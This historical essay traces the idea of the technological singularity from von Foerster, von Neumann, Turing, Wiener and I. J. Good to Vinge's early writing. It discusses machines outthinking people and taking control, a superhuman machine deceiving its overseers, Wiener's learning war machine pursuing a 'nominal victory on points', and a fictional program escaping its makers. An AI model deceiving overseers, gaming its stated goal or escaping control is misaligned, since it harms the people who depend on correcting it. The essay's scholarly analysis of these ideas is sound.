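# What Good and Vinge meant by the technological singularity, and how the meaning changed

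## The word "singularity" in mathematics and in von Neumann's remark

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change beyond what people can foresee or direct. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines and far surpass human intelligence. In the 1980s Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, called such a turning point the singularity, and his 1993 essay made the term widely known. Inventors, philosophers and the heads of AI companies have since used the word, not always with the same meaning.

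They also disagree on whether to welcome it. In November 2026 researchers met in Vienna for a "Doomsday Conference" on threats to human existence. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), a report of the meeting, experts have warned since the 1960s of the dangers of a singularity in AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the word more hopefully in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is neither good nor bad.

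### Exponential growth and finite-time growth

A mathematical singularity is a point where a formula stops giving an ordinary value. For example, the expression 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is a fixed future date, has a singularity at t = T. As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the fraction grows without limit. At t = T, the formula would require dividing by zero, which has no answer. Mathematicians say that the expression "goes to infinity" at T.

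Exponential growth has no such point. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at equal intervals, and its value on any given date is finite. The table compares the two kinds of growth. Both quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after fifty years.

| Years elapsed (t) | Exponential growth, 2^(t/50) | Finite-time growth, 100/(100 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.5 | 10 |
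| 99 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 99.9 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 4 | no value |

The exponential quantity reaches about a million after a thousand years. The other quantity takes fifty years to double the first time, then twenty-five, then twelve and a half. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit within the first 100 years, and the quantity grows without limit as year 100 approaches.

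The difference comes from how much each member of the population adds. In exponential growth, each member adds the same amount per year however many others there are, so the total N grows at a rate aN, where a is a constant. In the simplest model where each member adds more as the population grows, N grows at a rate aN². By calculus, the reciprocal 1/N then falls by a every year, so it reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite.

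An exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense, however steep it is, though people often informally call any very steep curve a singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later based his forecasts on exponential curves, which therefore have no singularity either.

### A population formula with a date in it

The best-known worked example of growth that becomes infinite in a finite time concerns human population. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday* in *Science* with two of his students, Mora and Amiot. *Doomsday* begins with fruit flies competing in a milk bottle, where more flies means less for each, so growth slows as their numbers rise. Humans, however, can talk to one another and pool their efforts. The three therefore assumed that a larger human population copes better with nature, so that growth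 per head rises with numbers. Because of this assumption, the population given by their formula becomes infinite in a finite time.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve of this type that fitted them best:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people alive and t is the date in years. Across some hundred generations, the population estimates typically lay within about 7 percent of the curve. At t = 2026.87 the formula divides by zero, and the three called this a "singularity". The decimal .87 falls on 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. Naming the exact day was showmanship, since their own margin of error was five and a half years either way.

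They wrote as if they were confident about the curve. They calculated that Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. They themselves had to project only 4 percent beyond their last observation.

For 2024, the formula's result is too high by a factor of nearly eight. The gap between t = 2024 and the fatal date is 2.87 years. Raised to the power 0.99, this is 2.84, and 179 billion divided by 2.84 gives 63 billion people. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) gives the United Nations estimate for that year as about 8.2 billion.

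The formula predicted world population rather well for three decades. According to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, while the historian Alan MacEachern, cited by IBTimes UK, says it fell below around 1993. Real growth peaked in 1963 at about 2.3 percent a year, when the formula gave only about 1.6 percent, so population at first rose above the prediction. Real growth then slowed while the formula's rate kept rising. By 2024 the formula's rate was 34 percent a year, which would require more than one baby annually from every woman of childbearing age.

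The infinity marked a date before which the law of growth had to fail; it did not forecast an event. The equation could not show how the law would fail. A famine or a plague could have broken it, but in fact birth rates fell. The equation closely fit two thousand years of data, but that fit could not reveal when people would start having fewer children. For any t beyond 2026.87, the equation raises a negative number to a fractional power, so the result is not a real number.

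It is unclear how seriously von Foerster meant the paper. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, considers whether it was a dire warning, satire or a mathematical parlour trick, and notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician. But von Foerster and his colleagues clearly held that the singularity was a disaster people could still avert by controlling their numbers. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, which would roughly halve the birth rate. They thought building one would be very difficult but not impossible.

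### Ulam's report of a conversation

Two years before that paper, the word had appeared in print in a remark about technology. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who did much to create game theory and the electronic computer, died in February 1957. The American Mathematical Society asked his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos laboratory, to write a tribute. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology was progressing ever faster and changing the way people live. He wrote that this progress seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", and that human affairs "as we know them" could not go on after it.

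Ulam's whole account of the remark is this one sentence, a paraphrase without quotation marks. He gives no date for the conversation, and it is impossible to tell whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity". The sentence already appears, exactly as printed, in the first draft, which Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957 with an apology for its haste. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. The draft survives with their letters (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958).

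"Essential singularity" is a technical term from complex analysis, the study of functions whose inputs and outputs may involve the square root of −1. It means something different from the blow-up in the population formula. The function 1/(T − t) has a pole at T, a fairly mild kind of singularity. The size of its value grows without limit as t approaches T from any direction, and multiplying by (T − t) removes the singularity.

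At an essential singularity no such repair works, because the function has no limit there, finite or infinite. The standard example is e^(1/z) at z = 0. As z approaches 0, the function grows to infinity if z is positive and tends to 0 if z is negative. If z approaches along the imaginary axis, the function's value keeps circling the origin at distance 1. By Picard's theorem, in any disc around an essential singularity, however small, the function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception.

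If Ulam meant "essential singularity" strictly, the term suits a breakdown of prediction better than explosive growth. A hint that he had the mathematics in mind comes on the next page of the tribute, where he compares the way von Neumann forecast political events from his knowledge of history to "analytic continuation", the technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is first known. This technique cannot supply a value at an essential singularity. But Ulam does not connect the two passages, and mathematicians can use technical terms loosely in conversation, so "essential" may have been only emphasis.

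The sentence contains three modest claims: technology is accelerating, a break in human history appears to lie ahead, and life after the break would not resemble life before it. There is no mention of machines, superhuman or otherwise, and no equation or date. The sentence does not predict human extinction, since "as we know them" leaves room for human affairs of another kind, and it contains no judgment about whether the change would be good or bad. Vinge, who quoted the sentence in 1993, thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind.

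### What worried von Neumann in 1955

Von Neumann's own account of accelerating technology supports that reading. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, which *Fortune* magazine printed in June 1955 when he was a member of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, von Neumann (1955) argued that the trouble was lack of room. Human habits and reaction times change little, so faster machines had mainly widened the area over which people act rather than shortened the time that things take. For two centuries industry and states could absorb the strain by spreading outwards, but by the 1950s their operations had grown to the size of the earth and had no room left to spread.

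Von Neumann put nuclear war first among the dangers. He thought a small invention in weapons might now decide a war before the other side could devise a counter. He also spent several pages on the climate. He wrote that microscopic layers of coloured matter, spread over the polar ice, could melt it at a cost comparable to that of building the railways, and he expected states to try such things within decades and to find uses for them in war. He discussed computers under automation, describing machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes, and expected them to run industrial processes and help with economic planning. He did not discuss whether they might outthink people, although he designed computers himself, was working on a general theory of automata, and was better placed than almost anyone to raise the question.

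In the second half of *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann argues that there is no way to keep the useful inventions and ban the harmful ones. The sciences are so intertwined, he says, that a ban would have to end all technical progress. Useful and dangerous techniques are also so close together that every country would have a motive to cheat, and an authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could exist only if the world had already solved its political problems. "For progress there is no cure", he wrote. He thought people would have to rely instead on a long run of small, correct decisions.

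Von Neumann doubted that anyone could forecast the outcome. Even smaller technical changes had transformed politics and society in ways that were "not a priori predictable", and most first guesses about them had been wrong. He described the process as useful and constructive but also dangerous, and took some comfort in the fact that humanity had come through such tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble". Ulam recalled that almost as soon as the Second World War ended, von Neumann had wrongly thought another calamity extremely likely.

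### Separate ideas under one word

Later writers on the singularity often combine several ideas that are separate in these early texts. One is runaway growth, in which a quantity grows faster as it gets larger. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that population grows this way. Their argument did not involve a superhuman mind, and they were confident enough in their prediction to name a specific day.

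Another is superhuman intelligence, meaning any mind, artificial or enhanced human, well above the best human minds. It need not lead to runaway growth. If engineers built a single machine that outthought every scientist alive, but each slightly better successor took twenty years of factory work, the world would have superhuman intelligence and quite slow progress. If the machine also published its plans and kept to them, people could foresee much of what came next.

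The prediction limit is the claim that people cannot forecast what happens after superhuman intelligence exists. Von Neumann held a related but broader and milder view, that large technical changes are unpredictable no matter who or what makes them. Being unable to predict is also different from being unable to control, since the driver of a car without brakes on a straight hill can predict the next minute very well but cannot stop the car.

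"Loss of control" can refer to three different losses. One is the loss of control over technological change, meaning the ability to slow, stop or steer it. People can lose this even while they fully control their machines. Suppose that several companies own machines far cleverer than any person, and that every machine does what its owner wants and shuts down on command. If each company fears falling behind the others, and no government can make them all slow down, people have lost control of the process. Von Neumann doubted in 1955 that people had much of this control to begin with, and his doubt did not depend on clever machines.

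Now suppose a treaty lets governments halt the work whenever they like, so that they regain control of the process. Ministers find, however, that the machines' advice is better than their own, and after some years they sign whatever the machines recommend. They can still switch the machines off, but human primacy, the condition in which humans make the decisions that shape the future, is gone.

People can agree on every fact of that last case and still judge it differently. Someone who thinks humans govern badly may be glad to see the machines decide, while someone who prizes self-government will not. This judgement is the valuation, and it doesn't follow from any of the other ideas. A writer can also hold it with little theory, simply hoping for or dreading what is coming.

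An event's definition is also separate from its consequences and from whether people welcome it. A flood is water over land that is normally dry. Floods often drown people, but if everyone lives on stilts and nobody drowns, there has still been a flood. Farmers in ancient Egypt depended on the yearly flood of the Nile and welcomed it, while a villager might lose a house to a flood, but the word means the same thing in both cases.

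The test is whether the word still applies without the consequence. Suppose that superhuman machines arrive and people keep control of them in all three senses. For a writer who defines the singularity as the arrival of superhuman intelligence and expects loss of control to follow, the singularity has happened and the expectation was wrong, but for a writer who defines it as the loss of control, it has not happened.

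## Turing, Wiener and Good on machines that outthink people

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, asked in two radio talks in 1951 whether computers might outthink the people who build them, a question von Neumann did not raise in 1955. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, later built an argument on the idea of machines that design better machines.

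### Turing's two radio talks

Turing (1951) gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* as a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester. He asked his listeners to suppose that thinking machines were possible and to consider the consequences of building them. He expected intellectuals to resist for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. He argued that the machines would soon outstrip human thought, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he said, citing Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

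Butler imagined a country whose people had banned advanced machinery before it could overtake them. Singularity Weblog's *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity* quotes him calling for people to destroy "every machine of every sort". Turing did not call for this. As his "therefore" shows, he inferred the takeover from the machines' superior thinking rather than making it part of the definition of a thinking machine. His machines improve through long life and conversation. He did not suggest in the talk that they would design their own successors, a step Good added.

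The BBC broadcast the other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on its Third Programme on 15 May 1951. Turing (1951) mainly wanted to defend the description of digital computers as brains, but he also asked where people would stand if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. He suggested that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but said that even so, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes this passage and Good's 1965 paper, and traces the idea of artificial superintelligence to them.

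In that passage people still control the machines, because they can turn them off, and have lost only their place as the cleverest species. Turing thus described two futures in which machines outthink people, one where the machines take control and another where people keep control but still feel humbled.

### Wiener on machines too fast to correct

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought people could lose control of a machine no cleverer than they were because of its speed. Wiener (1960) pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a paper in *Science*, that a fast machine may finish a task long before anyone understands how it is doing it, so that by the time they understand, it is too late to object.

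The danger comes from combining speed with learning. A machine that learns from experience how to achieve a purpose may find a strategy its programmers never considered, one that meets the purpose as they stated it but not as they meant it. Wiener's example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the programmers' rules for scoring a win differ from what the country wants, the machine may go for "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice the nation to get it. He compared such machines to the enchanted broom in the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, which keeps fetching water, as the boy ordered, until he nearly drowns.

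Wiener concluded that when people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they must be quite sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want. He also thought that people would want machines to be both intelligent and obedient, as a slave-owner wants a slave to be, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together.

Wiener's argument doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence or runaway growth. It would apply to a fairly stupid machine in charge of missiles. Defining the singularity as loss of control would therefore include his war machine, even if no machine ever outthought a person.

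### Good's remarks of 1951 and 1959

Good was born in London in 1916, the son of a Jewish watchmaker who had fled Poland. He was a mathematical prodigy and a strong chess player. For much of the Second World War, he was Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat writes that the two men played chess and talked about intelligent machines (*Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*).

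When Good later gave references for the intelligence explosion, the earliest was his *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (Good, 1951). Hartree was a physicist who spoke in the same BBC series as Turing. In the review, Good suggested that a machine would probably pass from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior once it "could do its own programming". In that single sentence, he did not say what would happen after a machine crossed this threshold, or mention control or danger. Good evidently came to regard the remark as the origin of his idea, though a reader in 1951 could hardly have recognized the idea in it.

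Eight years later, Good (1959) described the explosion in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a research report for IBM (perceptrons were early artificial neural networks). He argued that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could set it to design a better one. At that point an "explosion" would "clearly occur", and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. Barrat dates the idea to talks that Good gave in 1962, which is at least three years too late.

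Good wrote that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines dealt with the problem. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. A year later, Wiener published similar advice about getting the purpose right before starting the machine.

Good was sure the intelligence explosion would happen but unsure how it would turn out. He used the same word for an event that might end in paradise or in everyone's death, so neither outcome can have been part of its meaning. The 1959 passage also shows that he had human extinction in mind from the start.

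### The oracle of 1962

Good gave a fuller account in 1962 in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a short chapter in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of half-formed ideas that he edited. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and human forms had existed for only about a million of them. A machine with an ordinary baby's intelligence would cost many times more than the lizard machine, but one with the intelligence of "the baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

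At that stage, Good wrote, there would be "an explosive development in science". Medicine and other pressing fields would make major advances every month, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". In a note, he defined "explosive" as far faster than had ever occurred before in any science. He was comparing speed with the past, so his explosion is not a finite-time singularity like the one in von Foerster's population equation.

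Good expected the machines to offer useful political and economic advice, provided that people "motivated" them properly. He thought they would need to, because they would themselves cause overpopulation, by eliminating disease, and unemployment, by designing efficient robots. He answered the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain cannot have motives by saying that a homing missile behaves as if it had one, and that machines might feel pleasure and pain after all. Half a century later, the AI risk researchers Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) similarly argued that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences, and cited chess programs as an early example of goal-directed behaviour without consciousness.

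Good wrote only briefly, and partly in jest, about how to control the machines. The robots would take orders from people. Eventually there should be only one great machine, an "oracle" controlled by the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, however, the two machines could hold a summit conference by satellite and would presumably decide to merge. Good called this "a possible route to world government".

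It is hard to say how much of this Good meant. Taken literally, it is inconsistent, because the United Nations controls the oracle, yet the machines settle the future of the Cold War between themselves without consulting anyone. The danger Good named was war between machines. He did not consider in this chapter what would happen if the single oracle stopped following instructions, although he had written about extermination three years earlier.

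Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978, but admitted that he might be wrong. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case machines would be excellent at retrieving information and would write music and poetry very quickly, but without much inspiration. The main hope of an explosion would then lie in breeding human geniuses. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, but if it did, the geniuses might find a way through it.

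An editorial note at the end of the chapter raised another difficulty, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The note's example, psychical research, is dated, but the objection is sound. More intelligence speeds up science only where a lack of intelligence is holding it back. For example, a more intelligent designer could not shorten a drug trial that must follow patients for ten years.

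### The 1965 argument, step by step

The best-known version is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Most of its fifty-odd pages concern how the brain might store memories and meanings. The intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph near the beginning, and its argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
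2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

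Good's definition requires the machine to far surpass people at every intellectual activity. A machine that beat every chess champion but could not write a decent letter would not qualify, nor would one that only matched the best people at everything. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine must surpass people at that too, and Good did not have to argue for it separately.

Good had to argue that anyone would build such a machine. B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people could make human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a bad investment. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for about double the cost. Bowden had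 compared the cost of a machine with the cost of a person, but an ultraintelligent machine would do things that no number of people could do.

Good's factor of two was a guess. It resembles the step from the ordinary baby to the baby Newton in the 1962 chapter, where a little more machinery produces much more intelligence. A few pages later, Good gave a reason to doubt it when he noted that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human brain and added, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" If they are not, then tripling the number of neurons is not enough, and the way they are connected must matter more than he allowed. But his conclusion does not depend on the exact figure, because Bowden's objection would also fail at ten times the cost if the machine were valuable enough.

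### The missing premise

The weak point in the argument is the claim that the machine could design "even better machines". The definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, but not that it could design a machine better than itself. People might have built the first one with the help of a lucky discovery, or it might already be close to the best that anyone can build, which would leave even a better designer little to improve.

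Even if each machine can design a better one, an intelligence explosion need not follow. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its successor scores 110. If each later gain is half the size of the one before, the next machines score 115, 117.5 and 118.75, and the scores never reach 120. If instead each machine is 10 percent better than its designer, the eighth successor scores more than 200, and the scores keep rising without limit.

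The argument therefore also needs the premise that ultraintelligent machines can keep designing machines better than themselves, without the gains shrinking towards nothing. Good knew this, since his "odds on" bet in 1962 against a ceiling assumed much the same thing. He left this premise out of the 1965 paragraph and wrote "unquestionably". The philosopher David Chalmers later stated a premise of this kind explicitly in a formal version of the argument.

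A machine that could design a better one might never do so, because its owners forbid it, nobody has the money to build the result, or the machine itself refuses. Good discussed only refusal. He mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine would not design its successor for fear of losing its job, and replied that such a machine could improve itself by acquiring new equipment until it had changed "out of all recognition". That answers the objection about a selfish machine, but a government could still limit the equipment. Good's argument shows at most that an intelligence explosion would be possible. To conclude that it would happen, one must also assume that people would allow it or could not stop it.

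### What the machine would be worth

Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". This is a strong claim, and Good never argued for it directly. He hoped that machines might solve the problems "created by microbes and men", along with any that the machines themselves created. Barrat connects the sentence with the nuclear arms race and with Good's experience of the war, in which computing machines had helped to defeat Germany. That is plausible, and Good later described the sentence as his words during the Cold War, but the paper does not mention nuclear weapons in connection with it.

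Good placed his hope in a single invention, so if he was right, delaying it was dangerous. Von Neumann had also feared nuclear war, but he hoped that people would get through by making a long series of small, correct decisions.

Good then estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine, using John Maynard Keynes as his unit. The economist C. F. Carter had put Keynes's value to the world at no less than 100,000 million pounds. Good thought the machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or 10^17 pounds. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or 100 million pounds, to build it. On those figures, the money would be well spent even if the chance of success were only one in a billion.

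But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value might be negative. Suppose the machine has a probability p of being worth plus one megakeynes and a probability 1 − p of being worth minus one. Its expected value is then 2p − 1 megakeynes, which is zero when p is one half and negative when p is smaller. Higher stakes therefore strengthen the case for building the machine if it is likely to do good, and equally strengthen the case against building it if it is likely to do harm. Good did not estimate p. He wrote only that the machine would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", but that the race might instead become "redundant".

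Barrat overstates Good's optimism when he writes that Good saw the machine as an "inescapable and beneficial milestone". Good hoped for a great benefit but did not claim to know that it would come. He said that people would fear and respect the machines and might even love them, and he asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle an obsolete one.

### The proviso about a docile machine

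People who quote the argument often leave out its final proviso. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superhuman AI safe, puts a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make" in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. The organism.earth collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* does the same, although it includes the sentence about human survival. Barrat complains that writers almost always omit both the proviso and that sentence. Vinge (1993) kept the proviso in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, though he thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of the runaway.

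Good had made the same cut himself. In his conclusions, more than forty pages after the famous paragraph, he repeated that the machine would be "the last invention that man need make" and gave the intelligence explosion as the reason, but he did not repeat the condition that the machine be docile. He may have thought one warning was enough.

Under this clause, the machine must be docile, meaning willing to help, and people must be able to keep it under control. Good did not assume that people would know how to control it. They would have to ask the machine, so they would rely on its good will before they had learned to control it. Advice from a docile machine might make them safer, but they would have no reason to trust advice from one that was not docile, since it would by definition be far better than they were at deceiving people.

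Wiener's doubt about intelligent slaves applies here. Good gave no reason to expect the machine to be docile. He wrote that people would teach the first machine much as they teach a child, by positive and negative reinforcement, but he was explaining how it would learn language and meaning, and he did not say that this training would also make it obedient.

Good also did not discuss whether a docile machine would design docile successors. "Later machines will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines", he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" If people could not guess the principles, they could hardly check that the designs would keep people in charge. They would have to trust the first machine to build docile successors, and those successors to do the same.

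That remark is also a partial version of the prediction limit. Good expected the first machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, work in a highly parallel way and handle ordinary language with ease. He did not claim to foresee its descendants, and he wrote in his conclusions that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". Good, like Vinge after him, saw this inability to imagine the result as a consequence of the explosion.

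Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. This was more cautious than the guess of 1978, but it was still wrong. He did better on the design. As Barrat points out, neural networks later became one of the main tools of artificial intelligence, though many researchers in the 1960s expected more from written rules.

### Good's later papers and the note of 1998

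Good returned to the subject in a 1970 paper on the future social repercussions of computers. By then he had moved the expected date to the early 1990s. He also discussed the suggestion, which Turing had raised in his BBC talk, that people could simply pull out the plug.

Good's 1982 paper "Ethical Machines" was more reassuring. He proposed that a machine might read what people have written about ethics, infer one or more consistent ethical systems from it, and work out their consequences. He thought an ultraintelligent machine ought to be able to do this, and counted that as a reason not to fear it. Vinge credits him with a related idea, a "Meta-Golden Rule" for how superior minds should treat inferior ones.

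The reassurance is weaker than it looks, because a machine could work out what an ethical system requires without acting on it, just as a burglar can understand property law and still steal. In 1959 Good had said that people must give the machines the aim of serving human beings, and being able to reason about ethics does not give a machine that aim.

Sixteen years later Good was much gloomier. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote a playful one in the third person, which was not read out at the ceremony. In it he said he now suspected that the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings".

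The note is known through Barrat, who got it from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for thirty years, and printed a few sentences of it. No other published copy is known. Before she found the document, Pendleton had told Barrat that Good had changed his mind, which somewhat supports Barrat's account of it, but the rest of the biography might change the tone of those sentences. Virginia Tech, where Good had taught, reissued his 1965 paper in 2005 with the word "survival" still in place. This is little evidence of his opinion at the time, because reprints normally keep the original wording.

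In 1998 he explained the change of word by blaming competition between countries, in which each builds the machine because it expects the others to. People would be unable to stop or slow the process, and the machines would take over as a result. He did not say that the machines would turn out wicked or that the problem of control had no technical solution. In 1962 he had still joked about the rivalry between America and Russia, saying that their machines would settle it for them.

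Barrat calls the note a U-turn, and as a forecast it was one. Good had changed his mind about how likely the machine was to be a disaster, but he had already thought it might be. He had written of extermination in 1959, and in 1965 he wrote that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine did not change, and it does not mention control. A machine that far surpasses every human intellect is ultraintelligent whether or not it obeys its owners, and by Good's argument it would design better machines and start an intelligence explosion in either case. Disobedience would undermine only his promise that people need never invent anything again, because they would badly need a way to control the machine. Good treated control as a condition of the benefit, and in 1998 he no longer expected people to meet it.

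## Vinge's first uses of the word, 1982–1992

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) came to the subject by trying to write stories about it. He earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, writing most of his fiction in the summers and over Christmas. He seems to have started without knowing Good's work. He told Blaschke in *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, that he had since discovered Good's 1965 paper and thought it did "a very clear-cut job".

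### The story that nobody could write

The first story Vinge sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!", appeared in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966. In the story, government researchers connect the brain of a chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, to an electronic memory bank and, by mistake, also to the government's main databank, so he can look up everything the government knows. Norman expects to be punished severely if anyone finds out, so he runs away and uses what he knows to stay ahead of his pursuers. Vinge told Blaschke that the ending touches on how radically such a technique might change the world, though he did not yet have a word for the change.

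A review by The Alexandrian treats the story as Vinge's first attempt to ask what happens when science creates a truly superhuman intellect, and gives his answer as "something incomprehensible". That answer fits the ending better than it fits Norman, a frightened animal. He knows more than any person, but Vinge and his readers could easily follow his motives.

The obvious sequel would have given a human the same treatment. Vinge later recalled that when he tried such a story, John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

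Authors can portray people somewhat cleverer than themselves. Conan Doyle knew the solution before he planted the clues for Sherlock Holmes, and a playwright can spend a week on a reply that the heroine makes at once. But extra time helps only with thoughts that the author could have had eventually, so it wouldn't help an author portray a character as far above the author as the author is above a chimpanzee.

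Vinge came a little closer to the idea in his novella "True Names" (1981). Hackers meet under false identities in a shared visual world inside a computer network. Kelly (2010), in *Singular Visionary*, points out that Vinge imagined this three years before William Gibson described cyberspace in *Neuromancer*. Two of the hackers seize so much of the world's computing power that they briefly have superhuman abilities, which they then give up. Their enemy, whom they take for a person, turns out to be a security program that a government agency had left running. Vinge wrote this story about a machine that escaped its makers' control before he first called anything a singularity.

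Marvin Minsky, who directed the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, wrote an afterword for the book. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series from the University of Houston, Minsky expected that people would say what they wanted and intelligent systems would do it, and he warned that this could be dangerous. Wiener had made much the same point in 1960.

### The panel of 1982

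Vinge told Blaschke that he first used the word in its new sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University. He had already dated it to 1982 in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes in its *Singularity* entry. The two accounts agree, and Vinge had no obvious reason to invent the panel, but they are not independent evidence because both are his own, from about twenty years after the event.

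In the *Locus* interview, Vinge also recalled reasoning that if people ever created a mind equal to a human one, things would very soon be very different. He thought the result would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us".

This bases a claim about history on a difficulty in writing fiction. An author cannot work out the thoughts of a mind far more intelligent than his own. If such minds do the inventing, their thoughts determine what the world will contain, so nobody with human-level intelligence can predict that either.

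The argument is weaker for forecasting the world than for writing a superhuman character, because a forecaster often needs to know only the outcome, while a novelist has to supply the steps that lead to it. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster cannot predict her moves, but he can safely predict that he will lose. Similarly, people might foresee that superhuman engineers would build better engines, and that the engines would still obey the conservation of energy, without being able to guess the design.

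### The *Omni* column of January 1983

Vinge first used the word in print in *Omni*, an American magazine of popular science and science fiction. His piece of about 900 words ran in the opinion column "First Word" on page 10 of the January 1983 issue. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists it under 1983 as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity", and Danaylov (2012) reproduces the page in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* wrongly dates the piece to January 1993, two months before Vinge's better-known essay.

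In the passage that introduces the word, Vinge predicts that people will soon create "intelligences greater than our own". He calls this moment "a kind of singularity" in human history, as "impenetrable" as the centre of a black hole. He writes that the world "will pass far beyond our understanding".

A black hole forms when a very heavy star collapses so far that not even light can escape from the region around it. The boundary of that region is the event horizon. Physicists call the point at the centre, where the equations of general relativity give infinite values, the singularity. In *The Singularity*, Brand (1999) quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down there.

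Vinge's comparison draws on both the centre and the horizon of a black hole. He places his singularity at the centre, where known theory fails, but "impenetrable" better describes the horizon, which nobody outside can see past. An astronaut who crossed the horizon could see inside but could never report back. Vinge's limit also depends on the observer's position. He told Blaschke that the later world is unknowable "to people on our side of the singularity", which means that superhuman minds could still understand it.

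Von Foerster's population formula had a singularity because a quantity became infinite, but Vinge's version does not require anything to become infinite. Progress could become very slow after the first superhuman minds appeared, and ordinary people might still be unable to understand the world those minds had made.

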